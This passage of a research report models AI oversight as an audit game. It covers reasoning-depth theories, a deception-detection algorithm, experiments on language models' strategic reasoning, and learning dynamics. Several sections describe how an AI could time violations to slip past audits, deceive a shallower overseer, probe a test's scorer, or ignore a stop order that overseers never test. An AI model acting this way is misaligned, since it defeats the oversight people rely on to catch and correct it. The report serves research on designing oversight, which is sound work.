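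The 89% figure is also sensitive to τ. Once τ rises above about 1.6, the highest-level overseers stop auditing because they believe random AIs are too rare to justify it, and at τ = 3 no overseer at level 3 or above audits. The fractions are also averages over a population of AIs at different levels. If a developer deploys a million copies of one model, the copies probably all reason at the same level, so these averages may not describe any actual deployment.

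An overseer's decisions can depend as much on which AIs it has observed as on how many steps ahead it reasons. Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026), in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning*, combine the two models in one formula by multiplying the weight a level-k player puts on each lower level h by p^(k − h), where p lies between 0 and 1. At p = 1 this is the cognitive hierarchy, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the level-k model. They interpret p as how representative a player's sample of other players is. When p is low, players mostly see opponents who think nearly as deeply as they do. In the audit game with τ = 1.5, a level-3 overseer stops auditing once p falls below 0.75. If its tests mostly turn up sophisticated AIs that comply, it underestimates how many careless ones there are.

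The level-0 rule matters even more. An overseer would more naturally start from a test result, such as the AI violating in 5% of rounds, than from an AI that violates half the time at random. A level-1 overseer treats the 5% rate as fixed and never audits, because the rate is below its 10% threshold. A level-2 AI foresees this and violates every time, so the overseer loses 10 a round. Tsebelis named the overseer's mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. The cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 makes the outcome slightly less severe. If level-0 overseers still audit half the time, a level-2 AI is indifferent between violating and complying, and violation begins at level 3.

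### What a heavier penalty does

The paradox of penalties depends on the audit rate falling as the penalty rises, and on the AI knowing this. Suppose instead that the AI has a fixed belief that the overseer audits 15% of rounds, perhaps because it learned this in training. If it loses 8 when caught, a violation is worth 2 × 0.85 − 8 × 0.15 = +0.5 on average, so it violates. If it loses 18, a violation is worth 2 × 0.85 − 18 × 0.15 = −1, so it complies. The heavier penalty therefore deters violations, contrary to the equilibrium result.

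An overseer one level above this AI audits every round under the light penalty and stops auditing under the heavy one. Violations and auditing therefore both fall when the penalty rises, as they did among Rauhut and Junker's 196 participants.

Raising the loss from 8 to 18 lowers the audit rate needed to deter the AI from 20% to 10%, so it changes the behaviour only of an AI that believes the audit rate is between 10% and 20%. A level-3 AI still violates because it is sure nobody will audit, and a level-1 AI was already complying because it expects an audit half the time. In the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, no AI holds a belief in that range, so the larger penalty has no effect and the rates stay at 89% and 11%. If many AIs held beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 50%, the share that violate would fall from 40% to 20%.

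These players have wrong beliefs but never make a mistake in acting on them. Quantal response equilibrium, an older alternative, does the opposite. As Camerer and colleagues put it, it keeps the consistency between beliefs and choices and weakens the best response. Players know how the others behave on average, but they sometimes choose the worse action, and they do so less often the more it costs them. In the usual logit version,

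probability of violating = 1 / (1 + e^(−λd))

where d is the AI's average gain from violating rather than complying, and λ measures how sharply it responds to payoffs. The overseer follows the same rule with its own payoffs.

With λ = 1, the audit game settles at 45% auditing and 8% violation. Raising the AI's loss to 18 lowers auditing to 30% and violation to just under 2%, so the heavier penalty deters violations even though everyone's beliefs are correct. As λ grows, the solution approaches the ordinary equilibrium and the paradox returns. Rauhut and Junker's result is weak evidence for limited depth of reasoning in particular, because a little noise in people's choices would also produce it.

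Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer combine the two approaches in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*. Their model lets players differ in how sharply they respond to payoffs and lets each underestimate how sharply the others do. It includes the cognitive hierarchy as a special case.

### How far to trust the models

Neither theory determines what level 0 does, and in the audit game, lowering level 0's violation rate from 50% to 5% changed the level-1 overseer from always auditing to never auditing. Camerer and colleagues call uniform randomisation a placeholder. They chose it partly because their estimation method breaks down if the model gives zero probability to something a participant did. The choice seems harmless when participants pick numbers from 0 to 100, but for an AI with instructions, complying is at least as natural a starting point as choosing at random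 whether to comply.

A person's level may not carry over from one game to another either. Ebrahimi and colleagues list this among the questions that researchers have studied directly, citing Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), and the estimates of Camerer and colleagues give their own reasons for doubt. In one guessing game, τ roughly doubled when the stakes rose from $1 to $4 a round. In a pair of pricing games that differed mainly in whether players gained by matching one another's prices, the best-fitting values were 0.6 and 2.6. An overseer that measured an AI's depth on a guessing game would have little basis for assuming the same depth when the AI decides whether to violate. (Whether language models have a measurable depth at all is a separate question.)

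Analysts also have some freedom to adjust the model after seeing the data. In three of the games that Camerer and colleagues used, many people played the equilibrium strategy although no number of thinking steps leads to it. They excluded these games because including them made the best common estimate of τ for the data set 0, meaning that nobody does any steps of thinking. They correctly point out that the model would fit if some level-0 players happened to choose the equilibrium, but an analyst who can redefine level 0 for each game that doesn't fit can accommodate almost any result.

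However, they also estimated τ on all but one of their five data sets and used it to predict the one left out, which is a fair test for a model with one adjustable number. The predictions were only a little worse than when τ was fitted to the data being predicted. Direct evidence on beliefs also supports the cognitive hierarchy model's assumption that people expect a mixture of opponents. In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) had one group play games and another predict what the first had done. The predictors often expected a few people to play naively and others to best-respond to the naive players.

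For oversight, the most doubtful assumption may be that no player can conceive of someone who reasons more deeply than they do. This is plausible for students playing number-guessing games, who tend to be overconfident. But an overseer may well suspect that the AI is reasoning several steps further, even if the overseer can't work out what those steps are.

### When the overseer is the shallower player

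A player who can't follow an opponent's reasoning can still notice that the opponent doesn't fit its model. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) built an algorithm on this idea in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* and called it ℵ-IPOMDP, or aleph-IPOMDP. An IPOMDP, or interactive partially observable Markov decision process, is a model in which each player assigns probabilities to the types of opponent it might face, including what that opponent believes, down to a fixed depth. A player can represent only opponents who reason less deeply than it does. The aleph part adds an alarm for opponents who match none of the types the player can represent.

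They tested it in simulations of a bargaining game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver considers three types of sender. One makes offers at random, and the other two want to keep money for themselves and raise their offers after a refusal. Refusing a low offer makes sense only if the sender will respond by offering more, so the receiver accepts whatever a random sender offers.

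A sender that thinks one step deeper can exploit this. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a self-interested sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then offers very little. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so the low ones don't count against the receiver's conclusion, and it keeps accepting. On average, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

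The alarm runs two checks on each type of opponent the receiver can imagine:

- It simulates many sequences of offers that this type might have made, compresses them with the file-compression program gzip, and asks whether the real sequence compresses about as well. A long run of identical low offers compresses far better than random offers do.
- It simulates how much money the receiver should have earned by now against this type, and asks whether the actual total falls within that range.

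Once a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. When no types are left, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs and refuses every further offer, which leaves both sides worse off. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it would instead switch to the strategy whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

Alon and colleagues let the sender know exactly how the alarm works, so the sender can predict when it will go off. The sender still has to vary its offers and pay more to stay within the alarm's limits. At one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. A sender that insisted on keeping at least half the money would play only when the alarm was lenient.

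False alarms cost the receiver a lot of money in this game. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of sensitivity for the two checks. When the sender really was random, sensitive settings often triggered a false alarm, and the receiver then turned down money for the rest of the game. These refusals achieved nothing, because a random sender doesn't react to them. Even against one of the deceptive senders, some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half. No single setting was best against every opponent.

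A cautious overseer fares better in the audit game, because it can fall back on auditing every round, at a loss of 1 per round. Suppose an overseer believes the AI violates at random in 5% of rounds, so it doesn't audit, but it learns of each missed violation afterwards. It plans to start auditing after the 18th violation and continue for the rest of a 200-round deployment. If its belief is right, the chance of a false alarm, where it switches to auditing anyway, is only about 1.2%, and its expected total loss is about 100, half the loss from constant auditing. If the AI actually violates whenever it can, the overseer loses 180 before switching and at most 182 afterwards, compared with 2,000 if it never switched. Switching after the 12th violation would lower the worst case from 362 to 308 but raise the chance of a false alarm to about 30%.

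This alarm limits the damage but doesn't deter the AI, which can commit its 18 violations and then comply. In the bargaining game, by contrast, a sender that set off the alarm lost all its later earnings. The calculation also assumes that the overseer later learns of violations it missed. If the AI's violations can be found only by auditing, an overseer that never audits sees a perfect record, and neither check has anything to detect.

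## Do language models and their overseers reason in the way these models assume?

An overseer who wants to use a level-k model has to find out the AI's level first, and can't work it out from records of the audit game. Level-k play in that game cycles every four levels, so a compliant AI may be thinking one step ahead, or five, or nine. It may also have learned to comply without thinking about the overseer at all. Researchers have tried to measure the depth of language models' reasoning in other games, but in many of those, too, different levels can produce the same behavior.

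### Games that can't reveal depth

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, set out what a game needs if it is to reveal depth. Write a(k) for the action of a level-k player. The game can tell the levels apart up to level K only if

a(j) ≠ a(k) for all levels 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K

Each level best-responds to the level below, so once an action repeats, the sequence cycles. K is therefore at most one less than the number of different actions in the sequence. If each player has two actions and level 0 always takes one of them, nobody can measure depth beyond level 1.

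A game can fail this test even if it has many actions. Suppose two players each claim some of ten items, and both get nothing if they claim more than ten between them. If a level-0 player claims seven, level 1 claims the other three, and level 2 claims seven again. Zhang and Sarkar point out that an earlier experiment on language models used a game with this flaw. The prisoner's dilemma fails for a different reason, which is that every level above 0 defects, because defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does.

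In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) fitted both the level-k model and the cognitive hierarchy model to the choices of six language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, in 15 games, one of which was the prisoner's dilemma. The average level was between about 0.7 and 1.1 under level-k and between 0.4 and 1.2 under the cognitive hierarchy. Llama ranked first of the six under one and third under the other. Allowing levels above 3 barely improved the fit, and they conclude that level 3 is deep enough to describe these language models. But in a game where a level-5 player acts like a level-1 player, the fit would hardly improve even if some of the language models did reason more deeply.

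The two-thirds guessing game does better because the first few levels each have their own number (33, 22, 15, 10). But the game is famous, and a language model has probably read the solution many times, so a guess of 0 may come from memory rather than reasoning. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) argues, without new data, that language models play all well-known games from memory. Zhang and Sarkar cite experiments in which models kept using the familiar strategy after researchers changed the payoffs and therefore the equilibrium.

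### Ten levels, stated or inferred

Zhang and Sarkar altered three known games and built a new one, so that every level up to 9 or 10 has its own action.

- In the 11–20 game, as they changed it, two players each choose a number from 50 to 70 and earn that number. A player who is exactly 2 below the other earns an extra 24, and one who is exactly 1 below earns an extra 8. Level 0 chooses 70, level 1 chooses 68, and so on down to 50.
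- In the all-pay auction, both players bid from 0 to 10 and both pay their bids, but only the higher bidder wins the prize of 12. (They get 6 each if they tie.) Level k bids k.
- In the Nash demand game, each player demands part of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the smaller one still earns 80% of its value and the other earns nothing. Each level undercuts the one below by 1, from 20 down to 11, and level 10 gives way and demands 9.
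- In the new game, five players sit in a ring and each chooses a number from 1 to 20, which they earn. They get 10 more for being exactly 3 below their left neighbour and 3 more for being exactly 7 above their right neighbour.

A model could get through the first three games by spotting the first step and repeating it. This shortcut fails in the ring, where the levels run 20, 17, 14, 11 and then jump up to 18. The jump occurs because, against neighbours who choose 11, stepping down again to 8 earns 8 + 10 = 18, while choosing 18 earns 18 + 3 = 21.

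Four language models each played about 3,200 trials of these games against simulated opponents at levels 0 to 9. In some trials, the prompt stated the opponent's level. In the others, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past actions, with varying amounts of noise, and had to infer the level. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model took the action that Zhang and Sarkar count as correct, first for stated levels and then for levels inferred from the least noisy histories.

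| Model | 11–20 game | Ring | All-pay auction | Nash demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 86.0 / 64.4 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 71.1 / 65.6 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 |

When the prompt stated the level, three of the four models were right in 71% to 93% of trials, even in the ring game, which can't have been in their training data. Sonnet was right only about half the time, but it was within one level of the right answer in at least 91% of trials in every game. It worked out each best response correctly but stopped one step early. It began stopping early at about the point where the prompts switched from describing the opponent in words to giving a level number, so the cause may be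 the wording rather than the depth.

These results show what the models can do with a lot of help. The prompt told them "You are a rational game-theory player" and, for the higher levels, also explained the level-k rule. Nagel's students had no such help. Without these instructions, a model that can follow ten steps may not take even one.

### Did the models fail to infer depth?

I don't think the scores support Zhang and Sarkar's conclusion that inferring depth from an opponent's play "degrades accuracy sharply". The second figures look much worse in two of the games, but the comparison is affected by how the scoring treats the opponents' mistakes.

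 The simulated opponents choose each action with a probability proportional to

e^(λu)

where u is the action's payoff, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ is 10 in the least noisy histories. In the auction, a level-1 opponent therefore bids 1 in 67% of rounds, 2 in 22%, and 3 or more in 11%. Zhang and Sarkar count a bid of 2 as correct, since that is the best reply to someone who always bids 1. Against the opponent in the histories, however, a bid of 2 earns 7.4 on average and a bid of 3 earns 8.1. The gap is larger in the demand game, where the "correct" reply to a level-1 opponent earns 5.9 and the best reply earns 10.5. (These figures, and the ones in the next two paragraphs, are this report's own arithmetic from the published payoffs.)

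The models' low scores are about what good play would produce. A player who knew the opponents' exact probabilities and always picked the reply with the highest average payoff would score 80% in the 11–20 game (the four models scored 81% to 91%), 44% in the ring (55% to 66%), 10% in the auction (10% to 18%) and 0% in the demand game (0.5% to 2.5%). In the auction, that player would be within one level of the "correct" bid 90% of the time, and the models were within one level 78% to 90% of the time.

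The same goes for an error that Zhang and Sarkar highlight. Against level-9 opponents in the 11–20 game, the models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials, when the "correct" choice was 50. But choosing 70 earns 70 for certain, while choosing 50 earns about 68 on average. The models saw only 30 actions, not exact probabilities, so the best reply to a particular history will sometimes differ from the one these figures imply. Still, in their written reasoning the models usually predicted the opponent's most likely action correctly, which is consistent with successful inference.

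They did much worse with noisier histories, where the task itself was hard. At λ = 1, a level-5 opponent in the auction bids 5 in 14% of rounds and 6 in 13%, and 30 observations are too few to tell those rates apart reliably. An overseer reading an AI's logs has no reason to expect less noisy data.

The written reasoning also matters because it might show an overseer the AI's conjecture, which a record of behaviour doesn't. When the prompt stated the opponent's level, the belief a model wrote down nearly always fit its action. But these models had no reason to hide their beliefs. Zhang and Sarkar also checked only that the text and the action agreed, and they cite evidence that such text often leaves out what produced the answer.

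The models differed widely in how often they treated the opponent as someone thinking about them. In trials where the prompt included a history, DeepSeek wrote something of this kind 66% of the time and Sonnet 6%, though nothing in those prompts suggested it.

### One model, several depths

A level-k model gives each player a single level, but most of the language models tested in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) behave as if they had at least two. Kim gave the two-thirds guessing game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 50 times for each of three descriptions of the other players: humans, other AI models, and AI models "like you". For 23 of the models, the median guess was clearly lower against AI models than against humans. GPT-5's median fell from about 22 to 0, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 19 to 8. For two of the 23, the median rose again when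 the AI models were "like you". Across the other 21, the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, guessed 50 under all three descriptions.

If its guesses are read as levels of reasoning, GPT-5 thinks two steps ahead against people and unlimited steps ahead against machines. The guess therefore reflects what a model expects of its opponents at least as much as how deeply it can reason. An overseer who measured an AI's level in a game against people could be badly wrong about how it would treat an automated monitor.

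Kim calls this shift self-awareness, which seems too strong, because adjusting to a different opponent is ordinary strategic play. The words "like you" come closer to testing self-awareness, but they made little difference. Across the same 21 models, they lowered the median guess by a further 1.15 on average, and more than half of the models had the same median with and without them. Memorized text could also explain both answers, since the prompts named the game, and standard accounts of it describe people as thinking one or two steps ahead and perfectly rational players as choosing 0.

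Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared six versions of Qwen 2.5 with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Larger versions generally guessed lower, which Teo reads as deeper reasoning, but there were two exceptions. The largest guessed 44.4 every time, which is not the choice of any level if level 0 guesses 50. The 3-billion version guessed about 0.9 when its parameters were stored in 4 bits each and about 44.5 when they were stored in 8. Those guesses correspond to about ten steps of reasoning and less than one, and it's hard to believe that storing the parameters less precisely added nine steps.

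Teo also tested whether the models adjust during a repeated game. Four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put in a common pot, which pays every player 0.4 for each token in it. People usually start by giving about half and then give less. In the human data Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest model gave more when the game had no fixed end. But when it knew which round was the last, it almost always gave as much as before, although giving could no longer influence anyone. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a contribution level that suits the type of game and then keeps to it.

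Contributions are a poor measure of depth of reasoning, because giving nothing always pays more, so players at every level above 0 would give nothing from the first round. The experiment does show that these models didn't adapt over ten rounds as people do. Stronger models may adapt. Teo's working draft covers a single, older family of models, and he notes that more capable models in another benchmark did stop cooperating in the last round.

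### What people expect of a language model

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, asked 72 students to play the two-thirds guessing game for £3. Each student played against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. They guessed 29 on average against students and 23 against the language models, and the share who guessed 0 rose from 4% to 15%.

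The students always faced the models last, so some of the drop could come from having more time to think about the game. In one of the four sessions, the corresponding game against students was the first game played. Without that session, the difference in averages shrinks to about 4 and is no longer statistically significant, and the rise in guesses of 0 is of borderline significance. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, but more than a third guessed higher.

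Eleven students guessed 0 against the models. Six explained that the models would be able to reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. In fact, both models guessed 50. The students had no way to find this out while playing, and the mistake didn't cost them anything either, because any guess below 50 wins against two players who guess 50. (ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, the versions used, are now very old. The students' belief would be closer to the truth for the models that Kim tested.)

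*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) studies a setting closer to oversight, because the two sides have opposed interests. In each of 40 rounds, a person chose one of six points in a simulated computer network to defend, and an automated attacker chose one to attack. The 80 participants worked in software and IT. Half of them saw the payoffs and the result of each round. The other half also saw forecasts of the attack, calculated on the assumption that the attacker was a level-0 player.

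The forecasts made no clear difference. People with forecasts protected 85.9% of the data by value, compared with 85.3% for people without them. The study could have missed a modest benefit, because participants chose which version to play and everyone's score stayed high. Scores stayed high because only one point could fall in each round. The attacker was a small learning program, not a language model, and it moved mostly at random in the early rounds.

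The clearer result is that people defended the same point again 27% to 36% of the time after a successful defence, but only 8% to 13% of the time after a failure. Choosing at random would give 17%. A simple rule of staying after a win and moving after a loss would produce this pattern without any beliefs about the attacker. Aref and colleagues assumed the reasoning levels in their experiment, so it can't show whether anyone was reasoning at level 1.

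### Which beliefs carry over to an audit

The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that every player believes the others reason less deeply than it does, which fits the evidence badly. Fourteen of Kim's 28 language models had a median guess of 0 against AI models like themselves, which makes sense only if a player expects the others to reason as deeply as it does. Six of Barak and Costa-Gomes's students expected ChatGPT and Claude to reason as deeply as they did. A model of an overseer and an AI should at least allow each to suspect that the other reasons as deeply as it does.

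The equilibrium assumption that each side correctly predicts the other fits AIs somewhat better than people. Kim's models guessed about 20 against humans, not far from the 25 that would have won in Nagel's sessions, while the students' predictions about the language models were far off. This difference may well be common, since language models learn from a vast amount of text about how people behave, and people have much less information about any particular model. But one famous game is weak evidence, and models that predict people well in it may not be able to predict an overseer's private audit schedule.

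Small errors about reasoning depth also matter more in an audit. Sonnet's tendency to stop one step early would change the AI's action at every second level of the audit game. For example, an AI that should reason at level 3 would reason at level 2 and comply instead of violating.

AIs do sometimes reason about the people and programs that check them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. This is evidence that an AI can take an interest in how its work is judged, but an analyst can't infer from it how many steps ahead the agents were thinking or what they believed about the chance of being caught.

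None of these experiments measured how likely the AI thinks an audit is, the belief that determines its choice in the audit game. Researchers could give a model the payoffs, describe the overseer in several ways, ask for the expected audit rate, and see whether the model violates when its answer is below 20%. They would also need a neutral version with the actions labelled A and B, since a model may refuse to "violate" whatever audit rate it expects.

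The experiments also don't show whether people who think an AI is clever would audit it more. An overseer might expect a clever AI to comply for fear of an audit, or to violate because it has worked out that no audit is coming. Four of the eleven students who guessed 0 expected cooperation, and an overseer who expects cooperation has little reason to audit. An AI trained against an auditor would learn from playing against it, but the only AI in these experiments that learned from playing against its opponent was Aref and colleagues' attacker, which was not a language model.

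## What happens when overseer and AI learn about each other by interacting?

The best reply to the doubts about common knowledge is that an overseer and an AI may reach an equilibrium by learning, even if neither could have reasoned its way there. Without knowing anything about each other's payoffs, they could play many rounds, do more of whatever has worked, and stop changing once neither has anything to gain. Tsebelis made this argument. But in the audit game, play under the simplest learning rules circles the equilibrium instead of settling on it.

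### Learning from the record

In fictitious play, the oldest model of learning in games, each player assumes that the other will act with the same frequencies as in the past, and best-responds to that forecast. Suppose the overseer finds out after every round whether the AI violated, and the AI finds out whether the overseer audited. A player who is exactly indifferent doesn't audit or doesn't violate. In round 1 there is no audit and no violation. The rest follows from the payoffs (the traces in this section are this report's own calculations):

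| Rounds | Overseer | AI | Undetected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | does not audit | violates | 1 |
| 3 | audits | violates | 0 |
| 4–20 | audits | complies | 0 |
| 21–91 | does not audit | complies | 0 |
| 92–99 | does not audit | violates | 8 |
| 100–102 | audits | violates | 0 |
| 103–130 | audits | complies | 0 |
| 131–246 | does not audit | complies | 0 |
| 247–259 | does not audit | violates | 13 |

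After round 3, the overseer has seen two violations. It keeps auditing until violations make up only 10% of its record, which takes until round 20. By then the AI has seen 18 audits, and it complies until audits make up less than 20% of its own record, which takes until round 91. Then it violates eight times in a row before violations again exceed 10% of the overseer's record.

After 1,000 rounds, the overseer has audited in 20.9% of rounds and the AI has violated in 8.0%, fairly close to the equilibrium rates of 20% and 10%. Foster and Young (2001) confirm in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that long-run averages under fictitious play converge to the mixed equilibrium in games like this. An analyst who wanted only the averages could have estimated them well by calculating the equilibrium and ignoring the learning.

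The timing, however, does not fit equilibrium play. All 61 undetected violations in those 1,000 rounds come in five runs of 1, 8, 13, 17 and 22 rounds, and the next run lasts 28. If the two sides were randomising at the equilibrium rates, the chance that eight given rounds would all contain undetected violations would be about two in a billion.

An average also assumes that later rounds can make up for earlier ones. They can't if a single violation destroys the thing the overseer is protecting. It might seem that an overseer who takes violations seriously enough would avoid the problem, so suppose that a missed violation costs it 10,000 instead of 10. It now audits until round 20,000. The AI then waits until round 99,992, and commits eight undetected violations in a row, exactly as before. The higher stakes lengthen the quiet period and leave the run the same length, because the overseer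 still learns only from violations that have already happened. (Other learning rules limit an overseer's regret against any opponent, which is a different kind of guarantee and doesn't require play to settle down.)

### Learning by small steps

Fictitious play jumps between extremes, and a model in training changes gradually. In gradient learning, each player shifts its probabilities a little in whichever direction currently raises its payoff. With *a* as the audit rate, *v* as the violation rate and *s* as the step size, the audit game gives

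new *a* = *a* + *s*(10*v* − 1)

new *v* = *v* + *s*(2 − 10*a*)

and neither rate can go below 0 or above 1. Start at the equilibrium audit rate but with slightly too many violations, and let *s* be 0.05.

| Step | Audit rate | Violation rate | Undetected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 15% | 12% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| 7 | 18.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 5.5% | 16.1% | 15.2% |
| 14 | 24.7% | 31.5% | 23.7% |

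Except where a rate hits zero, every step moves the pair about 12% further from equilibrium. With much smaller steps, the pair would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

The paradox of penalties also looks different when both sides are learning. Suppose they are exactly at equilibrium when the AI's loss on being caught rises from 8 to 18. If both adjust in very small steps, violations fall from 10% to zero, the overseer checks less, and violations climb to 20%. They then swing between zero and 20% indefinitely. The average stays at 10%, as Tsebelis predicts, but someone who measured violations soon after the change would report that the penalty had worked.

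*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a similar difference between average and actual behaviour in large groups of learners. When the agents learn fast, their choices become unstable or chaotic and the system performs worse, even though the average number choosing each option still converges to its equilibrium value.

A deployed language model's weights usually stay fixed between versions, so for long periods only the overseer learns. This makes the overseer's task easier. If the AI breaks the rules at a constant rate that the overseer can observe, the overseer soon finds the right response. But the developer may train the next version against the current audit policy, and then the cycle repeats once per version instead of once every hundred rounds.

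### Can better learners do better?

The players above are unsophisticated learners. The overseer audits in long blocks, and a better learner would notice this and exploit it. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, considered players who start with beliefs about each other's entire strategy, including how it responds to past play, and update them by Bayes' rule. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, the players predict each other accurately in the long run and play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game, even if they don't know each other's payoffs.

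It's enough for each player to give the other's true strategy some positive probability, however small, a condition called a "grain of truth". To see why, suppose the AI follows a fixed, non-random policy, and the overseer gives that policy a probability of one in a million. Whenever the AI does something the overseer thought less than 50% likely, Bayes' rule more than doubles the probability of the true policy. A probability can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most 19 times.

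The difficulty is in getting the grain of truth. Foster and Young show why with players who each believe that the other acts at some fixed but unknown rate, and who consider every rate possible. An overseer with this belief audits every round while its estimate of the violation rate is above 10%, and never audits while it is below. That isn't a fixed rate, so the AI has given the overseer's real strategy a probability of zero. The AI's strategy isn't a fixed rate either. Both are careful Bayesians with open minds about the number they are estimating, and both are wrong about the kind of opponent they face. (Fictitious play is close to what such players would do.)

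Widening the range of strategies each player considers possible doesn't obviously help, because each player's best response then becomes more complicated, and the other's beliefs have to include that response too. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that if beliefs satisfy a diversity condition, in many repeated games each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain it would not play. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended this to a more general impossibility result.

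Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replied that players need to be able to learn only the optimal strategies, not every strategy they might have used. With this weaker requirement, players can rationally learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games. This result helps where an overseer and an AI both gain from matching each other, but the audit game is close to the opposite case.

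Foster and Young dropped the assumption that players are Bayesian and allowed any learning rule based on observed actions. In their example, two people play matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they don't. The prizes are a cone, a milkshake, a coke and a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes them.

The argument carries over to an audit game in which each side cares only about the current round. Suppose the overseer's loss from a missed violation is a private number drawn from a continuous range around 10, such as 10.0372…. The overseer is willing to randomise only if it forecasts violations at a rate of exactly 1 divided by that number. After any given number of rounds, there are finitely many possible records and therefore finitely many possible forecasts, so the chance that any of them equals that rate is zero.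 The overseer therefore always strictly prefers one action, and so does the AI. If both predicted well, each would foresee the other's action and best-respond to it, but no pair of fixed actions in this game is an equilibrium. So at least one side makes a bad forecast in every round.

The theorem holds however patient the players are. It applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, players choose every action with some probability in every equilibrium, and each payoff includes a small private random part. In these games, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium.

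The audit game isn't zero-sum, and patient players could both do better than at the usual equilibrium. Suppose the overseer never audits and the AI violates in exactly one round out of every 20. The overseer loses 0.5 a round on average and the AI gains 0.1, which is better for both, and each can punish the other for cheating by going back to the usual equilibrium. This is an equilibrium of the repeated game in which both sides predict each other perfectly, but an analyst who had calculated the usual rates of 20% and 10% would not have predicted it. The overseer's employer would also be unhappy with this arrangement.

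Foster and Young's impossibility result also depends on the players optimising perfectly. An overseer that follows a rule to audit one round in five at random, without considering each time whether an audit is worthwhile, is not rational in their sense, but the AI can learn its behaviour very easily.

### Learning without the other side's payoffs

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that no uncoupled learning process is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even when the game has only one. A process is uncoupled if the way each player adjusts doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. Gradient learning is uncoupled, since the overseer's step uses only its own payoffs and the AI's current violation rate. A cleverer rule would have the same limitation if it were also uncoupled.

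The theorem rules out only a process that is guaranteed to converge in every game, so some uncoupled processes may still converge in a game as simple as this one. But an overseer that doesn't know the AI's payoffs doesn't know which game it is in, so it can't easily choose a process that suits the game. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved a broader result for any dynamics that meet a minimal set of requirements, and concluded that Nash equilibria are an incomplete description of how players may behave in the long run.

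### When the record never contradicts a false belief

The discussion so far has assumed that each side sees everything the other does. In practice, an overseer often learns of a violation only by auditing, and in that case both sides can stop changing their behavior even though neither has learned the truth about the other.

Fudenberg and Levine described such states in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). Each player best-responds to its beliefs, which fit everything it observes but may be wrong about what the others would do in situations that never arise. A false belief can last indefinitely if nothing the player observes contradicts it. Self-confirming equilibria include every Nash equilibrium and many states that are not Nash equilibria.

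The audit game has at least two of these if the overseer sees only the rounds it audits. In one, the overseer wrongly believes that violations are rare and never audits, while the AI violates in every round. The overseer loses 10 a round, but the loss doesn't appear in its record. In the other, the overseer also never audits, but the AI complies in every round because it believes audits are common. If nobody tells the AI when it has passed an audit, it can't discover that there aren't any. The AI's false belief gives the overseer a payoff of 0, better than the −1 it gets at the Nash equilibrium.

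The overseer's record is identical in the two cases. The second is fragile, because a single experimental violation would give the AI a payoff of 2 and evidence against its false belief. Reinforcement learning makes a model try different actions, so the belief may not survive further training.

Audits don't remove the problem when the untested belief is about something other than ordinary violations. Suppose an overseer believes an AI would obey an order to stop, when in fact the AI would ignore it. The overseer audits a quarter of all rounds, which is enough to deter violations, so the AI complies for thousands of rounds and the overseer never has a reason to give the order. The overseer's belief is consistent with every action it has observed, and because of that belief it sees no point in setting up an independent way to cut the AI off. More rounds of the same kind won't correct the belief,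 because the overseer has no reason to give the order while the AI complies.

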